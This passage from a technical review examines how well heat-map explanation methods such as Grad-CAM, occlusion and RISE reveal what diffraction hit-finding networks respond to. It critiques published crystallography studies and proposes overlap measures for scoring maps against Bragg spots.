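Each round of Ke and colleagues' network shrinks the image's width about fourfold, because the convolution grid moves two pixels at a time and the pooling then halves the result. The width falls from 720 pixels to 180, then 45, about 11 and finally 3. Each of the three cells in a row therefore colours an area 240 pixels wide (720/3) in the overlay.

Each of those pixels merges a 2 × 2 block of detector pixels, so a cell covers 480 × 480 detector pixels, or about 230,000. A typical spot on the CSPAD has fewer than ten pixels and fills less than 1/23,000 of this area. Spots on the Rayonix are larger because the detector spreads the light from each one. Ke and colleagues point out one in LN83 that covers nearly 400 pixels, which would still fill less than 0.2% of a cell.

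Tracing the four rounds backwards shows that each cell's value can depend on a square 341 merged pixels on a side, which is larger than the cell's coloured square. A spot outside the coloured square may therefore have produced the value inside it. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells, so it cannot be used to identify which pixels within the larger square were responsible.

ResNet-101 has finer cells. Its last block reduces a 224-pixel input to 7 × 7 cells. Shrinking a 512-pixel frame to fit that input makes each cell about 73 pixels wide (512/7) in the original frame. Nawaz and colleagues report that their simulated frames from the DiffraNet collection were 512 × 512 pixels, but they don't state the size at which the frames entered the network. If they fed the frames in without shrinking them, the last block would produce 16 × 16 cells, each 32 pixels wide.

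Nawaz and colleagues may not have simply shrunk the frames. *DeepFreak*, the paper that introduced DiffraNet, reports that with frames reduced to 224 pixels, a similar network, ResNet-50, reached 96.79% accuracy on the training frames but only 72.08% on the validation frames. Nawaz and colleagues' ResNet-101 reached 98.3%, but the networks and the training differed, so the comparison is inconclusive. An auditor should report the input size along with the map, since it changes the area of a cell by a factor of five here.

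Selvaraju and colleagues give a grid of 14 × 14 cells for AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If a frame 512 pixels wide is shrunk to 224, each cell would span about 37 of the original pixels. Even this grid can be too coarse for thin objects. When the team used Grad-CAM maps to help outline objects in photographs, the method missed some very thin bicycles, and they suspected that the size of the grid was the cause.

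None of this is obvious from the finished overlay, because enlarging a 7 × 7 grid usually involves interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs. The blobs contain no more information than the 49 numbers, even though they appear to follow the image.

### Hiding parts of the frame

Occlusion needs no gradients. The auditor covers a region *r*, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls:

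*O*(*r*) = *y*ᶜ(*x*) − *y*ᶜ(*x* with *r* covered)

Covering each region of the frame in turn produces a map of how much the score depends on that region while the rest remains visible. A negative value means that covering the region raised the score.

The size of the patch affects the heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on photographs and preferred 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. When the toy hit finder scores an image with 50 spots, covering any one spot leaves 49, and the score stays at ten. Covering 45 spots lowers the score to five. A map made with small patches would therefore be blank, even though the score depends entirely on the spots. An auditor can try several patch sizes or cover the spots in groups.

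Covering a 720 × 720 pixel input with non-overlapping patches of 35 × 35 pixels takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs, one for each patch position. Ke and colleagues' network took 0.05 seconds for 64 frames, so the runs would take about a third of a second. But covering part of the original frame also means repeating the step that evens out the background, which took 5.7 seconds per 64 frames and brings the total to about 40 seconds. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would need 518,400 runs and nearly 13 hours. If the spot positions in a frame are known, it's faster to cover only the spots and, for comparison, a few equally large patches of background.

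Randomised Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) covers many places at once. It generates *N* random masks, usually several thousand. Each mask *M*ₘ has values near 1 where the image stays visible and near 0 where it is hidden. Pixel *i* then receives the average score of the masked images, weighted by how visible the pixel was:

*S*ᵢ = [1/(*N* × *q*)] Σₘ *y*ᶜ(*x* ⊙ *M*ₘ) × *M*ₘ(*i*)

Here *q* is the average visibility of a pixel. RISE shows which pixels tend to be visible when the score is high. It can reveal evidence that occlusion misses because similar evidence remains elsewhere in the image, but only if the masks hide enough of that evidence. In the toy example, masks that leave each spot visible half the time show about 25 of the 50 spots, so the score is almost always ten and the map would be flat. If each spot is visible only a tenth of the time, about five remain, and revealing one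 more raises the score by almost a full point on average. The usual masks are coarse grids enlarged to the size of the image, so a cell may contain many spots.

Vision transformers, a different type of network, can be used to produce attention maps. A transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each one by a list of numbers. Each layer updates a patch's list by mixing in information from the other patches, and the attention weights determine how much comes from each. An attention map usually displays the weights that feed the list used for classification, averaged within the last layer or multiplied through all the layers. The map shows how information was mixed, but a large weight can bring in evidence for a hit, evidence for a miss or nothing that affects the decision, and the weights are the same whichever class is being explained. With a 224-pixel input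 and 16-pixel patches, the map has 14 × 14 cells, so it has no particular advantage for small spots.

### Choices that change the picture

Two auditors can use the same method on the same frame and still get different maps, because each method leaves several settings open.

The *layer* determines both the size of the cells and what they respond to. After its second round of convolution, Ke and colleagues' network has 45 × 45 cells, each 16 pixels wide, which would locate spots much better than the final 3 × 3 grid. But HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply there, because two more rounds lie between those cells and the score. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM became progressively worse at locating objects in earlier layers, which respond to simple local features.

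The *class* should match the decision. DiffraNet divides its hits into weak, good and strong, so a map for "strong" may show what separates a strong pattern from a good one and leave out what separates either from a miss. In terms of the scores, Ke and colleagues' program keeps a frame when

*d* = log[exp(*y*(hit)) + exp(*y*(maybe))] − *y*(miss)

is positive. Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, so the auditor can use *d* in place of a class score. This removes an ambiguity. If the water ring adds 5 to all three scores, a map for "hit" alone will correctly show that the ring raised the hit score, but the ring had no effect on the decision. In *d*, its contribution cancels. HiResCAM's exact accounting does not carry over to *d*, because of the logarithm, but it does hold for the simpler difference *y*(hit) − *y*(miss).

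Taking the gradient *after softmax* changes its strength. With two classes, the gradient of the hit probability *p* is

∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ = *p*(1 − *p*) × [∂*y*(hit)/∂*x*ᵢ − ∂*y*(miss)/∂*x*ᵢ]

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 when *p* = 0.6 but 0.001 when *p* = 0.999. With equal score gradients, the map for the frame classified more confidently would be 240 times weaker. The map has the same pattern as a map of the difference between the scores, which is useful, but its strength doesn't indicate how much evidence the frame contains.

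Ke and colleagues mapped the gradient of the loss. In a network with two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, changing the label from "hit" to "miss" reverses the sign of every gradient and multiplies them all by the same factor. Once the auditor takes absolute values and rescales, the maps for "hit" and "miss" are identical. Ke and colleagues had three classes, so their "hit" and "miss" maps need not match exactly, but taking absolute values still hides whether brightening a pixel would favour a hit.

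Grad-CAM's final ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, also comes from a different task, locating objects in photographs. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the localization error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, which is a good reason to keep it for that task. But an auditor needs to see the background's effect too, including a bright ring that lowers the network's score for a hit, and the ReLU removes this evidence. For an audit, it is better to save the signed values and show positive and negative values in different colours.

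The choice of *baseline* limits what integrated gradients can detect, because a pixel that equals its baseline always receives an attribution of zero. If the baseline is the same frame with its spots replaced by local background, the map can highlight only the spots, and it will look reassuring even if the network uses the ring. A completely dark baseline allows both to appear, but it resembles the dark frames in LG36, so the map would explain what separates the frame from one without any X-rays. A baseline for testing the ring should keep the spots and remove the ring. Processing also affects what a pixel value of zero means. After Ke and colleagues' first normalisation step, it means average brightness. Occlusion and RISE have the same problem with the values used to fill the hidden areas. For example, a black square on a CSPAD frame looks like a gap between detector tiles.

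The heat map also depends on whether the gradient calculation stops at the processed image or continues back to the original frame. Ke and colleagues' processing compares each pixel with its neighbours and leaves a halo around bright spots. A map for the processed image can mark this halo, while a map for the original frame attributes the halo's effect to the pixels that produced it.

*Smoothing* a heat map weakens small signals. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels lowers the peak of a single-pixel spot to 1/(2π × 25), or about 0.6%, of its original height. A broad band such as the water ring keeps nearly all of its height, so blurring can make the ring seem more important than the spots. SmoothGrad instead averages the gradients from many copies of the frame with random noise added. This reduces the speckle in the map, but noise strong enough to do so may also hide the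 faintest spots.

A cut-off can make even a meaningless map look selective. Ke and colleagues set theirs at three standard deviations from the mean absolute gradient. If the gradients were pure Gaussian noise, about 0.9% of their absolute values would still pass, which is about 4,700 pixels in a 720 × 720 image. The number of marked pixels is therefore not evidence by itself that the map is meaningful, though their arrangement may be. *Deep neural networks for classifying complex features in diffraction images* (2019) instead draws contours from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and also uses them to control the transparency of the diffraction image. This directs the viewer to the highlighted region but makes a suspect feature elsewhere harder to notice.

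### What a map for "miss" can mean

The *colour scale* causes the most trouble on misses. Software usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, which Draelos and Carin describe as standard practice. Suppose Grad-CAM produces these values for four cells of a hit and four cells of a featureless miss:

| Frame | Raw values | Scaled to the map's own maximum | Scaled to the hit's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
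| Hit | 8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 | 1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 |
| Miss | 0.02, 0.01, 0.015, 0.005 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 (rounded) |

When each heat map has its own color scale, the map of the miss has one bright red cell and two fairly strong ones. It looks more active than the map of the hit, even though its largest raw value is 400 times smaller. The auditor should use one scale for all the frames in a comparison and print the raw maximum beside each map.

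The raw maximum can also help show that a class is absent. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for the five classes that a network ranked highest in each photograph, and treated a class as absent if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. A map was counted as correct if it peaked on the right object, or if its maximum fell below the threshold for a class that was not in the photograph. Grad-CAM succeeded 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for an older method. This supports keeping the raw values, but the rule failed in about 30% of cases, which is too often to rely on it for deleting frames.

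Even with a sensible scale, a map for "miss" may have nothing to display. Each class score includes a constant, called the bias, that does not depend on the frame. Consider a two-class network whose feature maps respond only to spots. On an empty frame they are all zero, and only the biases remain. If the bias is 2 for "miss" and −1 for "hit", the probability of a miss is

exp(2)/[exp(2) + exp(−1)] = 0.95

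The network classifies the frame as a "miss" with 95% confidence, and the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps are both blank. Blank maps are correct here because nothing in the frame raised the score for "miss".

Another network could reach the same answer with features that respond to empty patches. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − *b*), where *b* is the brightness of the brightest pixel in its patch, is active on dark patches and inactive when a spot appears. Its map for "miss" would cover the empty parts of the frame. This network also detects spots, but a network that classified every dim frame as a miss could produce a similar map, so a diffuse map doesn't show whether a network is using a shortcut.

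Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient in the second step of Grad-CAM, using −∂*y*ᶜ/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ to highlight regions that count against class *c*. They call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those regions should make the network more confident in *c*. The method helps only if the image contains something to remove. On a hit, the counterfactual map for "miss" should highlight the spots, but on a true miss, the spots that would change the answer are absent, so the map can't highlight them.

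An ordinary gradient map of the hit score can still be computed for an empty frame, and it shows where slightly brighter pixels would raise the score. But a slight change may be too small to activate a unit that would respond to a real spot. For example, a unit that computes max(0, *x* − 5), where *x* is a pixel's brightness, has a gradient of zero at *x* = 0, although a spot with brightness 20 would raise its output to 15. The gradient map would show that pixel as irrelevant even though the network can detect a spot there.

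The more useful map for a miss comes from reversing occlusion. Instead of hiding part of the frame, the auditor adds a realistic spot, or a small group of spots, at position *r* and records the change:

*I*(*r*) = *y*(hit)(*x* with spots added at *r*) − *y*(hit)(*x*)

This map shows where the network would have responded to spots if there had been any. A low value near the edge of the frame would mean that the network fails to detect spots there, and a low value along the water ring would suggest that the bright background interferes with detection. As with occlusion, the size of the group of spots matters, because a single spot should not turn an empty frame into a hit. The auditor needs to know where the network would overlook a crystal's spots before anyone deletes the frames classified as misses.

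### Choosing a method for small, sparse spots

For a network like Ke and colleagues', HiResCAM on the last feature maps is a good first check of which broad areas affected the score, but its cells are far too large to separate spots from their surroundings. Occlusion can separate them because the auditor chooses exactly what to remove. In the table, a forward pass is one run of the network and a backward pass is one gradient calculation.

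| Method | Cost per frame | Resolution | Suitable use for small, sparse spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | One forward and one backward pass | One pixel | Finding pixels to which the score is sensitive; can go blank on strong hits |
| Integrated gradients | Tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes | One pixel | Dividing the score among many spots, with a baseline chosen for the question |
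| LRP | One forward pass and one pass back through the layers | One pixel | Separating evidence for and against a hit, if the auditor reports the rule |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and a partial backward pass | One cell: 240 pixels in Ke and colleagues' network | Rough overview; safest when the network averages its final maps, as ResNet-101 does |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM plus one modified backward pass | One pixel, within areas that Grad-CAM selects | Illustration; poor evidence about individual spots |
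| HiResCAM | Same as Grad-CAM | Same as Grad-CAM | Dividing the score among broad areas when one fully connected layer follows the maps |
| Occlusion | One forward pass per patch | The patch, which can be a single spot | Comparing spots with background, singly and in groups; adding spots instead of hiding them suits misses |
| RISE | Several thousand forward passes | One mask cell, often coarse | Frames with many spots, if the masks hide most of them |
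| Attention map | One forward pass | One image patch, often 16 pixels of the input | Seeing how a transformer mixes information; poor evidence about the decision |

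## What heat-map studies of diffraction classifiers have found

Researchers who publish heat maps of hit finders usually report that the highlighted areas surround the Bragg spots. Their maps fit that description, but the evidence is thin because the main studies show selected frames, do not measure how closely the maps match the spots, and do not edit the frames to see whether the classifier's output changes. Some of the maps also come from classifiers that did worse than a conventional spot finder.

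### One gradient map from 2018

In 2018, Ke and colleagues published a gradient map of a single LG36 frame to illustrate a general claim that a trained network focuses on the areas that matter for classification and learns to ignore most noise and artefacts. One frame isn't enough to establish this claim, and LG36 was a favourable dataset.

The LG36 crystals consist of photosystem II, a protein complex with a large unit cell (the block that repeats throughout a crystal). A large unit cell produces crowded spots, and the lattice is often obvious. On LG36, the network kept 91.1% of the frames the expert had labelled as hits or maybes. On L498, where the spots are sparse and many cover only one pixel, it kept 69.0%. Heat maps of the L498 hits it missed would have been more informative than a map of a clear pattern.

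The step that evens out the background also made little difference to LG36, where the network succeeded on 95% of frames with a simple contrast adjustment and 96% with the full step. The gain on Rayonix frames was much larger. Ke and colleagues explain the Rayonix gain by saying that the step keeps artefacts and background from dominating the training. They could have tested this by comparing heat maps of the same Rayonix frame from both networks. If they are right, the weaker network's map should highlight more of the artefacts.

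The position of the sensitive pixels is also weak evidence that the network recognises Bragg spots. The pixels surround the spots, but in most frames the spots lie near the centre, which is why Ke and colleagues cropped the frames around the beam. A network that responded to any sharp, bright detail near the centre could produce a similar map. A map of a miss with a jet spike near the beam would help to distinguish between these explanations.

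The missing water ring seems more persuasive, but the cut-off could have hidden it. A cut-off three standard deviations above the mean tends to keep a few very sensitive pixels and remove many slightly sensitive ones. Suppose a 720 × 720 image has 200 spot pixels with an absolute gradient of 10, 50,000 ring pixels with an absolute gradient of 0.1, and zeros everywhere else. The mean is then about 0.014 and the standard deviation about 0.20, so the cut-off is about 0.61 and the map shows all the spot pixels but none of the ring.

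Suppose that every spot pixel brightens by a small amount *δ*. If the gradients all have the same sign, the loss changes by about 200 × 10 × *δ* = 2,000*δ*. Brightening every ring pixel by the same amount changes it by about 50,000 × 0.1 × *δ* = 5,000*δ*. The ring as a whole would affect the loss more than the spots, although it does not appear on the map.

These numbers are invented. Evening out the background should weaken a broad ring's effect, but information about the ring's strength still reached the final layer of the LG36 network. Ke and colleagues could have checked whether the ring mattered by adding up the signed gradients over the whole ring before applying any cut-off.

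### What it takes to classify simulated frames

Most of the maps that Nawaz and colleagues published in 2023 come from DiffraNet, the collection that *DeepFreak* introduced in 2019. It has 25,000 simulated frames in five classes:

- *Blank*: no X-rays, only detector noise.
- *No crystal*: X-rays scattered by the carrier material, but no crystal.
- *Weak*: a crystal with small or faint spots.
- *Good*: a crystal with somewhat larger and clearer spots.
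- *Strong*: a crystal with large, clear spots.

A hit finder should keep the last three classes and reject the first two.

The simulator uses the structure of photosystem II for every crystal and varies the crystal's orientation and the brightness of the X-ray pulse from frame to frame. It draws the brightness from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean and sets negative values to zero. About 16% of draws are negative, and these probably produce the Blank frames, which make up 16.4% of the test frames in the published results (2,069 of 12,599).

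This design makes overall brightness a useful clue. A frame without X-rays is much darker than one with them, and a brighter pulse produces both stronger spots and more scattering from the air and water. A classifier could therefore separate Blank from Strong without recognising any spots. Telling No crystal from Weak should be harder, because both contain X-ray scattering and the spots in Weak frames may be faint.

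The random forest in *DeepFreak* scored 98.45% on the simulated frames, which shows how little information about position the task requires. Its input summarized texture using six measures, such as contrast and correlation, calculated from how often pairs of pixel values occurred at distances of one, two, five and eight pixels along two diagonals. Bragg spots affect these measures because they put bright pixels next to dark ones, but the measures do not record where the spots are, or whether spots or something else changed the texture.

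The same forest did badly on 457 real frames, although it now only had to tell diffraction from no diffraction. It scored 43.86%, and 45.2% after the frames' average brightness was matched to the simulation. The convolutional network scored 76.06% and 72.05% on the same two versions. The higher scores on real frames, such as the network's 94.51%, came after the developers searched again for settings that suited real data. A classifier can therefore score well on DiffraNet using features that fail on a real detector, and a heat map of a simulated frame may show features that are useful only in the simulation.

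### How well the mapped networks worked

Nawaz and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-101 on DiffraNet, where they scored 98.1% and 98.3%. Most of AlexNet's errors were between neighbouring grades of hit, such as Weak and Good, which doesn't affect which frames an experiment keeps. When the five classes are merged into hits and misses, AlexNet's only errors in 12,599 frames were rejecting 27 of the 7,262 hits.

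All 27 were Weak frames. An auditor would most want heat maps of these frames, because each records diffraction from a crystal and the experiment would have deleted it. The published figures instead show maps of typical Strong and Blank frames, which do not explain why the network overlooked these crystals.

The results on real frames were much less impressive. Nawaz and colleagues used LN83 and LN84 with Ke and colleagues' labels. The table compares their networks with the earlier one and the DIALS spot finder. "Hits kept" includes maybes.

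| Dataset and measure | AlexNet | ResNet-101 | Ke and colleagues' network | DIALS spot finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN83, accuracy | 82.2% | 90.4% | 96.0% | not given |
| LN83, hits kept | 75.5% | 85.6% | 98.5% | 85.8% |
| LN83, misses rejected | 84.8% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| LN84, accuracy | 87.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | not given |
| LN84, hits kept | 95.9% | unclear | 98.5% | 69.9% |
| LN84, misses rejected | 80.0% | 92.8% | 89.9% | 99.6% |

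The unclear entry in the published table is an error, because the percentages of LN84 hits that ResNet-101 kept and rejected add up to 96% instead of 100%.

Nawaz and colleagues describe their accuracy on real data as slightly lower than that of the earlier work. This is fair for LN84, where ResNet-101 did slightly better than the earlier work, but on LN83 AlexNet was 13.8 percentage points behind and failed to identify almost a quarter of the hits. The spot finder beat AlexNet on both hits and misses in LN83, and it beat ResNet-101 clearly on misses and very slightly on hits. The networks did better on LN84, where the spot finder failed to identify 30.1% of the hits.

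AlexNet's accuracy on LN83 makes it look better at finding hits than it is. *Weakly supervised learning for pattern classification in serial femtosecond crystallography* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the same dataset, and its percentages fit a total of 409 hits and maybes among the 2,000 frames. For example, its reported rates of 96.09% and 92.18% are 393 and 377 out of 409. A program that called every frame a miss would then be right about 80% of the time, only two points below AlexNet. AlexNet did learn something, because it kept three quarters of the hits and that program would keep none. But it lost the other quarter, so a heat map of this network explains a classifier that should not be used to delete data.

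### Reconstructing a frame from inside the network

Before computing heat maps, Nawaz and colleagues investigated what information AlexNet's layers retain. They used layer inversion, which tries to recover a frame from the numbers that a layer produces. The procedure starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts it until the layer responds to it much as it did to the original frame. In simplified form, it looks for the image

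*x*\* = argmin over *x* of [‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*₀)‖ + *R*(*x*)]

Here *x*₀ is the original frame, Φ is the layer's output, and *R* is a penalty on images that look like noise.

Nawaz and colleagues inverted all five convolutional layers. The reconstructions became fuzzier in deeper layers but still resembled the original frames. The reconstructions of a Strong frame also looked different from those of a No crystal frame, and the team concludes that the network learned different representations for the two classes.

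This supports the modest claim that the convolutional layers preserve enough information to tell the two frames apart. But the frames already looked different, so any layer that preserved most of its input would give different reconstructions, whether or not it had learned to recognise crystals. AlexNet's fully connected layers could also discard much of what the reconstructions show.

The penalty can also cause the opposite error, by removing spots that the layer retains. Part of it is total variation, which in its simplest version is the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels. A single pixel 100 units brighter than its four neighbours adds 4 × 100 = 400 to the penalty. Spreading the same 100 units evenly over a 10 × 10 square leaves a difference of one unit along a border of 40 pixel edges, which adds 40. The procedure therefore favours a faint smudge over a sharp spot, so a missing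 spot in the reconstruction doesn't prove that the layer had lost it.

### The Grad-CAM maps

Researchers had made heat maps of diffraction frames before 2023. *Deep neural networks for classifying complex features in diffraction images* used Grad-CAM++ contours in 2019. Nawaz and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2021), who highlighted areas with Bragg spots using class activation maps, the method that Grad-CAM extends. Nawaz and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that earlier work had provided no qualitative evidence of how hit-finding networks work internally, overlooking the gradient map from 2018.

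What Nawaz and colleagues added was a wider range of conditions. They computed Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM maps in four settings:

1. AlexNet with all five DiffraNet classes.
2. AlexNet retrained with the classes merged into hits and misses.
3. ResNet-101 on DiffraNet, using its last block of convolutions.
4. Randomly selected hits and misses from LN83 and LN84.

In the simulated hits, both networks highlighted regions around Bragg spots, with slight differences between the two networks. The highlighted areas grew from Blank to Strong. In LN83 and LN84, hits had higher activations than misses, but the networks highlighted fewer regions than in the simulated frames. Nawaz and colleagues attribute this difference to the real data having fewer visible spots.

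The agreement between AlexNet and ResNet-101 makes it somewhat less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one architecture. But both networks learned from the same frames and labels, so they could easily have learned the same shortcut. Both sets of heat maps were also made with Grad-CAM, which would introduce some of the same distortions in each.

Nawaz and colleagues also drew histograms of the activation values for randomly selected Blank and Strong frames. They interpret the higher values in Strong frames as a sign of Bragg spots. However, Strong frames differ from Blank ones in containing X-rays, scattering from air and water, and a crystal, and any of these could have raised the activations.

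Brightness alone can raise Grad-CAM values. In a convolutional layer without constant terms, doubling every pixel doubles every sum, and ReLU and pooling preserve the doubling. If the gradients stay the same, the Grad-CAM values double too. The effect won't be exact in real networks, because they have constant terms and preprocessing may reduce differences in brightness. Still, even a network with random weights would tend to show higher activations for brighter frames.

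A better comparison would pair "No crystal" frames with "Weak" frames of similar total brightness. Better still, the simulator could produce each frame with and without the crystal, keeping the pulse and background the same. Any difference in the maps would then have to come from the crystal.

The explanation for the real frames needs a similar check. If the number of visible spots determines how much of the map is highlighted, the highlighted area should increase with the spot count among the LN83 hits. Nawaz and colleagues had a spot finder that could supply the counts, but they don't report this comparison. They also don't discuss the shadow of the conveyor belt, a possible shortcut in both datasets.

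Choosing the LN83 and LN84 frames at random kept the team from picking the most flattering maps, but a random sample has to be large to show that exceptions are rare. Suppose an auditor maps ten random hits and the highlighted areas fall on the spots every time. At 95% confidence, the share of hits whose maps highlight other areas could still be as high as 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Nawaz and colleagues don't state how many frames they examined for each figure, so readers can't make this calculation.

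Nawaz and colleagues draw their two main conclusions from different experiments. The Grad-CAM maps support the conclusion that the network "focuses on regions of the image where Bragg peaks are present". The reconstructions show that its layers encode the background along with the spots. In their closing paragraph, though, they write that the networks encode both in order to classify the frames. That would mean the background helps determine the classification, which neither experiment shows.

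Nawaz and colleagues rightly call their study qualitative. They report no score for the overlap between the maps and the spots. They did not compare the maps with those of a network with randomised weights, or edit a frame to see whether its classification changed. Their maps make it plausible that the networks respond to something near the spots.

### The same methods, a different conclusion

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the analysis of diffraction images* (Klaudel, 2021) describes a student summer project at DESY, the research centre near Hamburg's European XFEL. The project used almost the same methods as the 2023 paper but reached a more sceptical conclusion. Nawaz was one of Klaudel's supervisors, and Klaudel later co-authored the 2023 paper.

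Klaudel examined three versions of AlexNet, all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The first had only its fully connected layers retrained on simulated DiffraNet frames. The second had all its layers retrained on simulated frames. The third did too, and its fully connected layers were then trained further on real frames.

She concludes that even AlexNet is too deep for the sparse structure of diffraction images. Her reason is hard to tell, because she gives no accuracies or numerical scores for the maps. When she inverted layers, she accepted that a deep layer may produce an abstract image, but held that it should preserve the features that put the frame in its class. Her conclusion would make sense if the spots had disappeared from the reconstructions, but she does not say they had.

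Nawaz and colleagues found in 2023 that all five convolutional layers of AlexNet preserved a recognisable image. The inversion methods differed, and the networks may have too. Klaudel describes a second network that learns to turn a layer's output back into an image, whereas the later study adjusted each image's pixels directly. Without an agreed score, readers cannot tell whether the results changed or only their interpretation.

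She does not report how the heat maps compare across her three networks, which would have been useful. In the network with frozen convolutional layers, the final feature maps come from layers trained only on photographs. If its heat maps had looked just like those of the fully retrained network, the spots would probably have been highlighted because the layers respond to bright, sharp details in general. A clear difference would have suggested that training on diffraction frames had changed what the convolutional layers detect.

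Klaudel had no unused real frames left for a final test of the version trained further on real frames. DiffraNet divides its 457 real frames into a validation set of 366 and a test set of 91, and Klaudel trained on the first and validated on the second.

### Evidence without heat maps

Xie and colleagues' 2023 experiments on LN83, LN84 and LO19 provide evidence about what a hit finder needs and what its features contain, although the team did not make any heat maps.

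One experiment restricted the input so severely that the possible explanations became easier to list. After evening out the background, Xie and colleagues replaced each 720 × 720 frame with 720 numbers, one for each row:

*d*ᵢ = (largest value in row *i*) − (smallest value in row *i*)

A row with a bright spot gets a higher value than a row of smooth background. The value does not show the spot's horizontal position or the number of spots in the row.

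A network that received only the extremes of each row, and trained on just 200 labelled frames, kept 95.14% of the LN83 hits and rejected 96.22% of the misses. A network that received the whole image and trained on the same number of frames rejected every miss but kept only 51.06% of the hits. Most LN83 frames can therefore be classified without the two-dimensional arrangement of the spots, so a heat map that covers a lattice of spots is not enough for an auditor to conclude that the network recognised a lattice.

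Restricting the input reduces the number of possible shortcuts but does not remove them all. A jet spike or a faulty bright pixel raises *d*ᵢ just as a Bragg spot does. However, an auditor can directly calculate how each artefact changes the 720 numbers, which is much harder with a full image.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues checked whether a network's features showed which dataset a frame came from. They trained an ordinary network on LN83 and plotted its features for frames from LN83 and LO19, much as Ke and colleagues had done for LG36, with separate plots for hits, maybes and misses. They then repeated this with a network whose training penalised features that showed which dataset a frame came from. The two datasets overlapped more in the second network's plots, and that network kept 89.67% of the LO19 hits, compared with 70.37% for the ordinary network.

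The ordinary network's features therefore carried information about the dataset, which probably contributed to the lost hits. The two datasets share a detector but differ in protein and delivery system, so the information could have come from the spacing of the spots as well as the background. Ke and colleagues also caution that the coordinates in their own plot of this kind have no physical meaning and depend on a random starting value. This kind of evidence still complements a heat map, which cannot isolate information spread across the whole frame.

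### Which claims the studies support

The table shows how each study examined its classifier. An overlap score would measure how well the heat map matches the diffraction spots, and a randomisation check would compare the map with one from a network with random weights. Editing a frame would test whether the change affects the classifier's output.

| Study | Classifier and data | Visual evidence | Overlap score, randomisation check or edited frames | What the study can fairly claim |
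|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues (2018) | Small convolutional network; LG36 | Gradient map of one frame; plot of the final features | None reported | In one clear hit, the most sensitive pixels lay around the spots and apparently outside the water ring |
| Klaudel (2021) | Three versions of AlexNet; DiffraNet | Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and layer inversion; number of frames not given | None reported | The methods can be applied to diffraction frames; the claim that AlexNet is too deep lacks published scores |
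| Nawaz and colleagues (2023) | AlexNet and ResNet-101; DiffraNet, LN83 and LN84 | Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, layer inversion and activation histograms; number of frames not given | None reported | In the hits shown, highlighted regions included Bragg spots; AlexNet's convolutional layers retained both spots and background |
| Xie and colleagues (2023) | Networks using whole frames or row extremes; LN83, LN84 and LO19 | No heat maps; plots of the features | Not applicable to heat maps; the row extremes restrict the input instead | Row extremes are enough to classify most frames; an ordinary network's features can reveal the dataset |

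## Measuring how well a map matches the Bragg spots

The published studies describe their heat maps in words, so readers cannot tell whether a map follows the Bragg spots more closely than a smooth blob in the middle of the frame would. To score the match, an auditor needs a spot mask, a measure of agreement and a baseline. The spot mask is a binary image that marks which pixels belong to Bragg spots. The baseline is the score a map would get without any information about where the spots are.

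In the formulas below, *h*ᵢ is the heat map's value at pixel *i*, with negative values set to zero. *M* is the set of pixels in the mask, |*M*| is the number of pixels in that set, and *N* is the number of pixels in the frame.

### Four measures of overlap

The *pointing game* finds the highest value in each map and counts a success if it lies inside the mask. The score is the share of maps that succeed, so a map that marks only one spot out of 40 can get full credit. The software may also count near misses as successes. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) scored maps of photographs with a common program's default tolerance of 15 pixels. That tolerance makes little difference for a large target such as a dog, but it expands a Bragg spot 3 pixels wide into a target of about 900 pixels, a hundred times the spot's area.

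*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) adapts the game to medical images with several targets. It divides the image into 49 squares, ranks them by the map's average intensity in each, and checks in that order whether each square contains a target. This version suits diffraction frames better because it tests more than one point.

The *mass share* uses the whole map. It is the fraction of the map's total value that lies inside the mask:

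*P* = Σᵢ∈*M* *h*ᵢ / Σᵢ *h*ᵢ

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists this measure as the energy-based pointing game. Marking the background lowers a map's score but leaving out spots does not, so a map with all its mass on one spot scores 100%.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) penalises both errors. The auditor applies a threshold to the map, calls the set of pixels above it *B*, and computes

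IoU = |*B* ∩ *M*| / |*B* ∪ *M*|

The threshold strongly affects the IoU when targets are small. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations* marks every pixel above the 70th percentile of its map. In a 512 × 512 frame that is about 78,600 pixels, so if the spots cover 360 pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5% however good the map is. The paper also warns that a map can get too high an IoU by covering one large target and missing several small ones.

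*Enrichment* divides the mass share by the share that a completely even map would get:

*E* = *P* / (|*M*| / *N*)

An enrichment of 1 means that the map favours the spots no more than an even map does.

### An illustration with 40 spots

The following numbers are invented. A 512 × 512 frame has 40 spots of 9 pixels each, which fill 360 of its 262,144 pixels, or 0.14%. The heat map has 16 × 16 cells, each covering 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each spot lies in a different cell.

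An ideal map at this resolution spreads its mass evenly over the 40 cells that contain a spot. But only 9 of the 1,024 pixels in each cell belong to the spot, so the map puts 0.9% of its mass on the spots, and its IoU with the spot mask is also 0.9%. Judged by either number alone, the map would seem to have failed.

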